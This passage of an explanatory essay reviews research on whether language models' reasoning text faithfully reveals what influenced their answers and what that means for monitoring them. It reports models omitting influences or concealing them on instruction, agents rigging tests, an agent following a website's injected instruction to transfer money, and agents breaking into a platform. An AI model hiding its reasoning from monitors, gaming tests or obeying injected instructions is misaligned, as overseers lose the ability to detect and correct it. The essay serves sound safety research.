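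Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, attribute such failures to how easy the hints were to follow. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without written reasoning, so it can settle on C within a single forward pass and then write a post-hoc rationalization. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the text is part of the computation, and they argue that this makes it monitorable. If dangerous tasks are this hard, monitoring would offer more protection than the hint experiments suggest.

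Their experiments used only Gemini models, so in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the comparison of easy and hard hints with 11 models from six families. The hard hints required a calculation to find the suggested answer. One numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to C.

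With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points. With hard hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that did follow the hints worked out the calculation in their reasoning text.

This supports Emmons and colleagues, but partly because the models mostly ignored the hard hints, and a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose. Dhoot notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the models couldn't decode these hints or were just less inclined to follow them. Either way, few cases remain for checking whether the reasoning text reports a hint that influenced the answer.

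A second experiment separated models' need to write out their reasoning from their habit of doing so. Dhoot measured how much better each model decoded each of five kinds of encoded hint with reasoning text than without it. Most models needed the text to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Two other models needed it even for short logic puzzles that almost all the rest solved without it. No model hid its use of any kind of hint more than 30% of the time, and how much a model needed the text made little or no difference to how often it hid this. The openness that Emmons and colleagues attribute to need may therefore come partly from habit, which later training could change.

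### What the model needs the text for

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that dividing text into necessary and unnecessary is too coarse, because a model may need text to do the task but not to take account of the factor a monitor is looking for. They propose four levels of necessity and illustrate them with two examples, a model that cheats on a programming task and a model that diagnoses patients from symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as age. In the diagnosis example, the monitor has to say whether age influenced the diagnosis.

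| Level | Condition | Age in a diagnosis | Cheating on a programming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need text to reach its answer | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once | Both the task and the cheat are simple |
| 1 | The model needs text to reach its answer | It has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take account of age in a single pass | It needs text to find out that it can't solve the task honestly, but then cheats in a simple way |
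| 2 | The model can't process the factor separately from the text | Age slightly biases the written reasoning | It considers cheating here and there while working on the task |
| 3.m | The factor needs at least *m* consecutive forward passes mainly devoted to it | It has to reason about age for *m* passes in a row | It has to plan an elaborate cheat over *m* passes |

Each level includes the conditions of the ones before it. Even Level 3.m doesn't guarantee that the text mentions age, because a model can compute one thing while writing another, as the experiments with filler show.

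Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested Level 3.m, since a model must decode an encoded hint before using it. A patient's sex, however, needs no decoding. If it can influence a diagnosis that the model couldn't reach without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning text may be necessary and still not mention the patient's sex.

### Measuring how often the text should mention a factor

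It is hard to tell whether a patient's sex influenced one particular diagnosis. The software draws tokens at random, so a model can give different diagnoses for the same patient. If the diagnosis changes after someone removes the patient's sex from the prompt, the change may be due to chance. Bürger and colleagues therefore compare how often the model gives the correct diagnosis over many samples.

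Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning texts about a patient and gets the diagnosis right in 500 of them. Without the patient's sex in the prompt, it gets 400 out of 1,000 right. If *p₁₁* is the share of correct answers with the detail and *p₀₁* the share without it, the *total effect* is

TE = *p₁₁* − *p₀₁* = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

Dividing by the share of correct answers gives

R = TE / *p₁₁* = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20,

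and R counts as zero if the total effect is negative. Bürger and colleagues assume that the model would get no more than 400 right without any systematic influence from the patient's sex. At least 100 of the 500 correct diagnoses must then have involved such an influence, which is the 20%.

The true share could be higher. In one of their examples, a model relies on a laboratory value every time and is always right. When the value is missing, the model uses other evidence instead and is right half the time. R is only 0.5, although the value influenced every correct diagnosis.

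The next step is to count how often the reasoning text uses the detail. If π is that share among the texts that lead to a correct diagnosis, the score is

M = min(1, π / R).

If 10 of the 500 texts use the patient's sex in their reasoning, π is 0.02 and M is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. If 100 or more do, M is 1. A score below 1 means that the influence appears in the texts less often than it must have occurred.

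M₀ and M₁ both use this formula. M₀ covers every case in which the total effect is above 0.08. M₁ covers only the subset of these in which the model gives the correct answer with a probability below 1% when it has to reply at once. With ten possible diagnoses, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so in these cases the model's immediate answer strongly favours some other diagnosis. The model therefore can't have settled on the correct diagnosis first and then written an argument for it, which is how Emmons and colleagues explain omissions.

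The 1% condition may overstate how much the model needs the reasoning text in some cases. To get an immediate answer, the researchers skip the reasoning and write "The final answer is:" for the model. Liu and colleagues warned that such an unfamiliar format may itself make a model do worse.

### Thyroid patients and Olympic athletes

M₁ can be calculated only for questions that a model can rarely answer without reasoning text or guess correctly, and where single details matter. Bürger and colleagues chose three such tasks and added a set of questions with hints for comparison.

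| Task | What the model reads | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 22 details from a patient's record, including laboratory values | 10 diagnoses |
| DDXPlus, a set of invented patients | Age, sex and the transcript of an interview about symptoms | 48 diagnoses |
| Olympic athletes | 8 details, such as height, country and host city | 14 sports |
| Hinted exam questions | A multiple-choice question with a remark such as "I think the answer is A" | The options given |

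They tested four open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B. To see what a detail contributed, they deleted the sentence that contained it.

For each patient or athlete, they planned four batches of 1,000 reasoning texts, two with the detail and two without it. With batches of 100, a detail that has no effect could falsely pass the 0.08 threshold up to 14% of the time, compared with at most about 0.02% for batches of 1,000.

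The researchers used one batch to select the cases and the other to score them, because a detail whose true effect is close to the threshold passes only when chance inflates its measured effect. Using the same inflated figure to calculate R would make R too large and M too small, and the reasoning text would look worse than it is. To save computing time, they dropped details that had almost no effect in a smaller first sample. They reported a result only if the detail passed in more than five cases with the same correct answer, so that an accident of one prompt couldn't produce it.

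Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each detail as absent from the text, merely mentioned, or used in the reasoning. A mention did not count as use, because many texts begin by repeating the patient's record. One text, for example, first describes the patient as a 61-year-old man who is currently ill. It then argues from a raised level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a normal level of thyroxine that he has compensated hypothyroidism, and considers his illness as an alternative explanation. It never returns to his age or sex. In a check of 498 details, DeepSeek's classifications agreed with human labels on 93% to 95%. The human labellers counted doubtful cases as use, which biases their labels against finding omissions.

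For Qwen3-8B, the clearest omissions were in the thyroid task and involved the patient's sex and an entry called "query on thyroxine", which records whether there was a query about the patient's use of that hormone. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and the thyroxine entry at least 24%, but the text almost never reported these influences, and both M₀ and M₁ were close to zero. These percentages are averages over the patients for whom the detail had a large enough effect and the model needed the text, not all thyroid patients.

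M₁ was also well below 1 for age and sex in the DDXPlus task. It was slightly low for a family history of anaemia and for the host city of an athlete's Games, but neither result was statistically significant.

On the hinted questions, Qwen3-8B's text often left out the hint, as in earlier experiments, but the model never needed text to give the hinted answer, so M₁ was undefined. For the two smallest models, M₁ was defined and below 1. After writing out reasoning, they sometimes gave a hinted answer that they would hardly ever have given immediately, and the text still didn't always mention the hint. Even some of the classic failures with hints may therefore not be rationalizations of an answer that the model already had.

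### Where the influence enters

These results establish omissions at Level 1. They do not show whether the model uses the patient's sex only at the last step, after the reasoning text has already influenced the answer. If so, the text could accurately describe every earlier step.

Bürger and colleagues tested this with the two thyroid details, using only patients with compensated hypothyroidism:

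1. They took reasoning texts that Qwen3-8B had written without seeing the detail.
2. They interrupted each text at 20 evenly spaced points, forced an answer, and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed.
3. At that point, they put the detail back into the patient's record. They kept the words of the reasoning and the hidden states at those words as they were, so the model had only one forward pass in which to use the detail.
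4. They measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changed.

They call this change the *direct effect*. If the model normally used the detail only at the end, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. On average, the direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. If including the patient's sex raised the share of correct diagnoses by 10 percentage points, adding it at the end would raise that share by about 0.7 points.

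Most of the influence therefore came while the model was writing its reasoning. The detail seems to have changed what the model wrote about other things, just as the manager's bias changed the marks on her sheet. When the researchers kept only the words fixed and let the model recompute the hidden states behind them, the direct effect of the thyroxine entry rose to 22% of the total, so some of its influence can evidently pass through those states without changing the words.

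They conclude that these omissions reach at least Level 2, though the evidence is more limited here, with only 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine entry. By the time the model's preferred answer has stopped changing, the text may already contain a complete argument for the wrong diagnosis, and one more fact may not overturn it. The same fact could have changed which diagnosis the text argued for if the model had processed it in a single pass near the beginning. That would still count as Level 2, which includes factors processed in one or a few passes scattered through the reasoning. A small direct effect therefore shows that the detail mattered before the end, but not that the model had to think about it for long.

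### How serious the omissions are

Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The detail may subtly bias the reasoning toward one answer. The model may also use the detail implicitly. For example, normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, and the text might call a value normal without adding "for a man". Or the model may reason about the detail internally without writing that reasoning down. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

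The second is fairly innocent. A doctor might write the same notes without misleading her colleagues. But someone checking whether a model treats men and women differently could not tell from such text, even though the patient's sex had affected a good share of the diagnoses.

The text is *unfaithful* only if the detail it omits was among the factors that mattered most. The researchers assume that a detail was among them if it had a systematic effect that wasn't tiny, but they acknowledge that a detail could repeatedly decide close cases without being a key factor. In the invented example, the patient's sex raises the share of correct diagnoses from 40% to 50%. That is a large effect for one line in a medical record, but the laboratory values may still have contributed most to the diagnoses. A critic could accept every measurement and still say that the text left out only a minor influence.

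It is also hard to see why deleting the thyroxine sentence should change a diagnosis so often. In the sample records that Bürger and colleagues print, it reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use." Models can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Requiring more than five patients rules out the quirks of a single record, but the records all follow the same template, so a sentence could have a consistent effect unrelated to medicine. Replacing the thyroxine sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length would help to settle this. The reasoning text would still omit such an influence, but the influence would be less like the manager's bias and more like noise.

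The score also measures only omissions. A model whose text listed every detail as a factor in every diagnosis would get a perfect M₀ and M₁, but the text would not show which details had mattered. Siegel and colleagues raised the same problem about explanations that repeat the whole question.

The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, because the experiments needed so much computing, about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The tasks were harmless, and nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything. It is still unknown how often larger models leave out such influences, or how often any model leaves out a harmful motive. But even a small model on a harmless task can show that dependence isn't sufficient for faithful reasoning. If the measurements hold up, an answer can depend on reasoning text that leaves out something that helped produce the answer.

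### When the influence itself takes several steps

Bürger and colleagues partly agree with Emmons and colleagues. They expect reasoning text to become monitorable at Level 3.m if *m* is large enough, provided that nobody has trained the model against a monitor, the model has little control over what the text contains, and the text remains legible. They didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Duzan and Stickland's *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026).

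Duzan and Stickland gave seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, tasks with an irrelevant detail that could sway them. For example, a user choosing between two airlines might mention that one has been criticised for how it treats its workers. A second version of each task instructed the model to act on the detail without mentioning it. A monitor based on GPT-5, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning and judged whether it revealed the influence. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

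| Task | Detail present without instructions | Model told to act on it and conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as airlines | 16% | 62% |
| Ratings of essays, poems, job applicants and patients | 57% | 68% |
| Hard exam questions after examples with a pattern in the answers | 19% | 60% |
| Choice of a programming library | 93% | 94% |

Influences were usually easier to detect when the models had been told to hide them, because the models tended to mention that instruction in their reasoning. Even without a request for secrecy, a well-meant system prompt that told the models to focus on practical matters reduced detection for everyday choices from 16% to 5%, while the models changed their choices almost as often. A better monitor wouldn't have helped much, since the detection rate without instructions rose only to 27% when Duzan and Stickland counted an influence as detected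 if any of five monitors noticed it.

In the exam questions, the correct answers to the examples all fell in the same position, such as option E, and models often switched to the option that this pattern suggested. The monitor caught only 5% of these switches when Grok 3 Mini was excluded, whose text revealed the pattern in 75% of its switches. Reasoning text substantially improves accuracy on these questions, so models need it to answer well, but they don't need it to pick E. The exam questions are therefore weaker evidence against Emmons and colleagues than the thyroid cases, in which the model could hardly have given *that answer* without text.

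Duzan and Stickland replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts, so that the influence itself would require reasoning. In a shortened version, Meridian Air Group operates the airline, Meridian hires Kestrel Services for ground handling, and Kestrel was fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains had 6 or 15 links, with the facts out of order. The prompt also mentioned another company with a similar offence, close to the other airline but unconnected to it. A model therefore had to follow the links to find out which airline had the bad connection.

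For everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. (The 12% differs slightly from the table's figure because some details couldn't be turned into chains.) Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. In the programming task, it was already high and stayed almost the same. An influence is evidently easier to detect when the model has to work it out, as Emmons and colleagues would predict, but the monitor still missed about half the changed choices.

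Not all of those misses need be cases in which the model required text and left the influence out of it. Duzan and Stickland checked how well five of the models could trace the chains without writing. Each model had to say whether one option was connected to an offending company and whether the other was, and guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Without reasoning text, the models scored between 35% and 62% on the chains chosen for them. If a model either knew both answers or guessed both, it knew them for

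(0.35 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 13%

of the chains at the low end and 49% at the high end. By the standard of M₁, which allows a probability of at most 1%, many of these chains didn't require text.

Some of the changed choices may also have had nothing to do with the offence, because adding a long block of facts about company ownership can itself change a model's choice. In the programming task, the researchers allowed for this by comparing each chain with an equally long one about neutral facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. They describe no such comparison for the everyday choices. If the extra text alone caused some of the switches there, the offence had no influence in those cases, and the monitor was right to find no mention of it. For the Claude models, the monitor could also read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the offence that was in the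 original.

So the 51% is consistent with the idea that text becomes monitorable when the influence itself takes enough steps, but it doesn't show how many steps are enough. That number depends on the model. Chains of six links made the weaker models much less accurate without text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could still trace them, and it took chains of 15 to have the same effect. Duzan and Stickland warn that if stronger models can do more in a single pass, more of their reasoning may stay out of the text.

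## Faithful reasoning text that the answer does not need

If stronger models can do more in a single forward pass, their answers will depend less on the reasoning text they write. More of that text will be like the accountant's note to his client, which set out steps he had already taken in his head. Deleting such text doesn't change the answer, but the text can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

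### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model takes the same two steps or has just memorised the answer.

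They built an approximate copy of the model in which *features*, units that often stand for a recognisable concept, replace most of the neurons. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The copy might not work like the original, so they also intervened in the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
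- When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the best evidence that the model went through Texas.

In the experiment, the model answered "Austin" at once and wrote no reasoning. If it had first written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin," that sentence would have named the step the researchers found, but the model wouldn't have needed it to reach the answer.

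The sentence would still leave out a shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found, which leads directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. If the answer depended mostly on the shortcut, the sentence would omit its main cause. The swap suggests that it didn't, because changing the state was enough to change the answer. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and strong enough activation might override a shortcut that normally has a large effect.

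The same model gave a false account of how it adds 36 and 59, which Barez and colleagues cite as a warning. It described carrying the one, but the network follows two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the answer can't have depended on it. A deletion test would give the same result for this false explanation as for the sentence about Texas, which would be true.

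Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a different process. Perhaps the model would likewise write the sentence about Texas because people explain the answer that way, and would write it even if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The sentence would then be true by luck, and a reader would have no reason to trust the next one.

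### One cause for the text and the answer

For the match to be more than luck, the text and the answer need a common source. In the second diagram in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, inner reasoning leads separately to both. A transformer could do this in two ways. It could compute "Texas" while processing the question, cache the result, and use it both to write the text and to answer. Or it could work out "Texas" again each time from the question, which is still in its input. The text would then describe the method that produced the answer, but not the specific computation. That seems harmless, just as an accountant who recalculates 15% of 200 whenever someone asks isn't misreporting his method.

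A model can also use text that it doesn't need. Once the reasoning text includes "Texas", the final forward pass may read it from there, even though the model could have answered without it.

Poems written by the model Haiku provide some evidence that one internal state can shape both an ending and the words before it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. Across 25 poems, when they activated features for a word they had chosen, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A line of verse doesn't explain anything, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful, but the common-cause argument relies on the same causal structure.

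### Corrupting unneeded text

Suppose the model writes its true sentence about Dallas, and an experimenter changes "Texas" to "California". Researchers who equate faithfulness with dependence will call the text unfaithful if the model still answers "Austin" and faithful if it answers "Sacramento", even though the model wrote the same sentence in both cases. As in the Paris example, they penalise the model for ignoring a falsehood that somebody else inserted.

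nostalgebraist compares this with *self-repair*, a familiar complication in research on the insides of networks. Researchers alter one component, a later component compensates, and the output hardly changes. They find this annoying, but they don't conclude that the first component was deceptive.

The test can also err in the other direction, by giving a good score to a model that abandons a correct answer it could already give. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small open models four kinds of yes/no question: whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether someone's behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning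 with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations.

They then replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. On the anachronism task, every model changed more than half its answers, although reasoning text had improved accuracy there by only about one percentage point on average. The models evidently didn't need to write out their reasoning about anachronisms, but they followed bad reasoning when it was in their input. Their answers therefore depend heavily on the text by the corruption test but hardly at all by the deletion test. Neither test shows whether the models' original reasoning was true.

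### Answers that the model settles early

Another way to study unneeded text is to look for the answer inside the network before the text reveals it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning text, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

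- A *probe*, a small classifier trained for the purpose, predicted it from the model's hidden states.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and said which answer, if any, the reasoning had committed to.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers call text *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They measure it by how differently the two accuracies rise over the course of the text:

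performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A score near zero means the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as in the hidden states. Difficulty makes a large difference for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller one for GPT-OSS. Much of the text on easy questions was also unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

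One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This text misrepresents how certain the model was. It may still give the right reason for the answer, just as a teacher who already knows the solution can go through the options for a class and reject each one for its real defects.

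The performativity score can't distinguish these two things. Boppana and colleagues let the monitor report that the text hadn't reached an answer yet, so that the monitor wouldn't solve the question itself. After reading "Dallas is in Texas", it should therefore report no answer, while a probe might already find "Austin" in the hidden states. Any explanation that puts the reasons before the conclusion will look performative until it reaches the conclusion, even if every word is true.

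Some of the text does seem to reflect real uncertainty. The researchers counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or suddenly realised something on MMLU. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% of steps in the other responses. In a question about Python, for example, the model first favoured the answer that was correct for an older version. Its text then identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

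That is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. With a ratio of about two to one, a fair number of these steps still occur in responses where the model's confidence seems not to have shifted much. The written change of mind tended to come before the internal one for some models and questions, and after it for others.

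### Reasons invented for an answer

Cox and colleagues probed for the answer even earlier, at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. The researchers suggest that models work out the logic answers while they write, since the text helps most on logic. But the text raised average accuracy by between nine and ten points on both logic and sport, so how much it helps can't fully explain when an answer is readable in advance.

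The researchers *steered* the models, pushing their hidden states toward "yes" or "no" during writing, to test whether the probes had found something that influences the answer. This changed answers more often than a push of the same size in a random direction. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it gave a true premise and the right answer. When pushed toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. In other cases, steered models wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

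The previous researchers' steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried, but *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with two others. It studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, which a probe could predict with an AUC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When the researchers steered it toward using a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. On the benchmark that includes this example, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made Qwen use a tool. They judged that it had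 invented facts or intentions to justify the call in 53 of them.

So a model can write a fluent argument for a decision that had another cause, but this doesn't show that it does so when nobody is steering it. In the ordinary run, Qwen wrote that none of its tools could play a song, and that fact may well have determined its decision before it wrote anything. An early signal for "no tool" could itself be the model's recognition that the tool doesn't fit. Cox and colleagues think their probes detected concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer. They also acknowledge that they steered the answer tokens along with the reasoning, so part of the effect may have bypassed any earlier decision.

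A model that commits to an answer early can therefore write either a true report of its reasoning or a rationalization. For example, two models could write the same sentence about Dallas when one has worked out which state Dallas is in and the other has only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

| | Works out the state | Has memorised the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe find "Austin" before the text? | Yes | Yes |
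| Does deleting the text change the answer? | No | No |
| What is the answer if someone swaps Texas for California inside the network? | Sacramento | Austin |
| Is the sentence about Texas faithful? | Yes | No |

Neither the probe nor the deletion test can tell the two models apart, but the internal swap can.

### Whether bypassed text carries a signal

Some researchers treat text that the answer doesn't need as uninformative. Jia and Mu found that corrupting reasoning steps had little effect on easy tasks, and concluded that on those tasks "the trace carries no signal". Li and colleagues argue that in safety-critical settings, only text that reliably covaries with a model's outputs can provide meaningful insight. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder objection, that if answers stay the same after substantial edits to the text, the text may be only weakly coupled to the computation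 that produces them.

Jia and Mu qualify their conclusion later in the paper, saying their method can't rule out that the text faithfully reflects the model's computation even when the model frequently bypasses it. Their results therefore don't support the claim that the text carries no signal.

A barometer is useful for the same reason that a common cause is. Falling air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. Nobody can stop the storm by turning the needle back, but the needle still tells you that it is coming. In the Dallas example, there are likewise two probabilities to keep apart:

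P("Sacramento" | the model writes "California")

P("Sacramento" | an experimenter inserts "California" into the text about Dallas)

The first can be close to one, because the model writes "California" when the question is about Oakland, even when the second is close to zero, because the model knows where Dallas is. Bypass shows only that the second is low, but someone reading ordinary text relies on the first. Text can also covary with a model's outputs without influencing them, so Li and colleagues' proposed standard, taken literally, doesn't exclude unneeded text.

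Jia and Mu also say that on easy tasks the model ignores "its own reasoning", but it ignored a step that they had changed. In their example about apples, a model that bypasses the change continues with its own total, so the text it writes itself still agrees with its answer.

Their worry is reasonable, because when the answer doesn't need the reasoning text, only habits the model learned in training keep that text faithful. Jia and Mu add that a clean-looking text may hide a shortcut. So when a model bypasses its reasoning text, we lose one reason to expect the text to be informative, but the bypass isn't evidence that the text is uninformative.

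### What positive evidence would require

To show that unneeded text is faithful, a researcher would have to find the step inside the network that led to the answer, using evidence other than the text. She would then change that step and check that both the answer and the text change to match. For example, if she replaced Texas with California inside the network before the model wrote anything, the model should write "Dallas is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento." This text would be faithful even though Dallas is not in California, because it states the step the model used. She would also have to check that the text didn't omit anything of similar importance, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

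Steering the model in the Messi example changed both its text and its answer, which suggests that the two had a common cause. Whether the text was faithful depends on which part of the computation the researchers changed. If they had changed the network's representation of Messi's sport, "Messi is a basketball player" would have been an honest report of a false belief. But they steered the model toward "yes", so the sentence looks more like a rationalization of an answer the model had already reached.

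Lindsey and colleagues found the inner step and changed it, but they had no reasoning text to compare it with. They also chose their examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their cases can't show how often a model's explanation would match its computation.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing reasoning text in this way. Their test of shared concepts used only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Removing the shared concepts made the direct answer much less likely, while removing the same number of random concepts had almost no effect. This suggests that the model relies on similar concepts whether or not it writes out its reasoning first.

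But they recorded the concepts only at the answer position, so their main test doesn't examine what the text says. The shared concepts may also include some that represent the answer itself, which is the same in both conditions. Removing those would make the answer less likely however the model had reached it. The researchers also found individual examples in which concepts that strongly influenced the answer didn't appear in the reasoning text.

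*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how the meaning of a reasoning text changes as it progresses with how the model's hidden states change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two changed in more similar ways in faithful texts than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end. However, the method judges new texts against a pattern found in faithful ones, so it first needs a reliable way to identify faithful texts.

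None of these studies changed an inner step and checked whether the change appeared in reasoning text that the answer didn't need. A single faithful text that the answer didn't need would show that dependence isn't necessary for faithfulness, and the Dallas experiment makes it hard to believe that no model has ever written one. We don't know how often models write them.

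## What follows for monitoring a model's reasoning text

An overseer can act on what a model writes without knowing why the model wrote it. If a coding agent writes "Let's hack" and then rigs the tests it is supposed to pass, the overseer has caught it, even if it could have rigged them without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues cite several such cases, including one in which a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

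Their two reasons for monitoring reasoning text are necessity, because models need to write it on hard tasks, and propensity, because they tend to write it anyway. The argument from necessity has to establish that text a model needs also shows what matters. This step can fail because dependence isn't sufficient for faithfulness, and it does fail when the text is filler, is encoded, or omits something that influenced the answer. The argument from propensity needs text to be informative even when the answer doesn't depend on it, which is possible because dependence isn't necessary for faithfulness. So an overseer shouldn't discard reasoning text because it failed a deletion test, or trust it because it passed.

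Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their propensity to do so. Success in catching simple cheats probably depends more on propensity, since a model hardly needs to write "Let's hack" before it hard-codes an answer. That success may not last, because a model might learn that someone reads its text, or a training penalty on long texts might lead it to skip important steps.

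### What incriminating and clean text are worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks and sabotage 1,000 of them. A monitor reads the reasoning text and flags anything incriminating. It flags 60% of the sabotaged tasks and 0.5% of the honest ones, which makes 600 correct flags and 495 false alarms. A flagged task therefore has a 55% chance of being sabotage (600 in 1,095), compared with 1% before anyone read the text. Of the 98,905 unflagged tasks, 400 are sabotage, or 0.4%.

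In the next table, the share of sabotage visible to the monitor in the text varies, while the false alarm rate stays the same.

| Share of sabotage that shows in the text | Chance of sabotage after a flag | Chance of sabotage after clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 55% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 17% | 0.9% |

Even in the bottom row, where most sabotage leaves no trace in the text, a flag raises the probability of sabotage 17-fold. Clean text lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.9% in that row, but by a factor of about 100 in the top row.

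The general rule is

odds of sabotage after reading = odds before × P(text | sabotage) / P(text | honest work).

If the monitor catches a share *s* of sabotage in the text and has a false-alarm rate *f*, a flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by *s*/*f*, and clean text multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). When *f* is small, the factor for clean text is close to 1 − *s*, so clean text is reassuring only if sabotage rarely escapes the monitor. Sabotage can escape because the model never wrote the relevant reasoning, wrote it in a form the monitor can't read, or left it out of an otherwise readable text.

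Neither fraction measures whether the answer depended on the text. Dependence matters only indirectly, as one possible reason to expect *s* to be high. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that when a model doesn't have to think out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

A monitor's flags can also be misleading if honest work often looks suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, gives examples of false alarms from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged honest coding work because the reasoning text contained hacks that the model had tried and then removed.

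Incriminating text also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of reasoning text would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Ryan Greenblatt, who led an outside investigation, wrote that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation" (quoted in Gizmodo). He could use the transcripts without showing that the agents had needed to write them.

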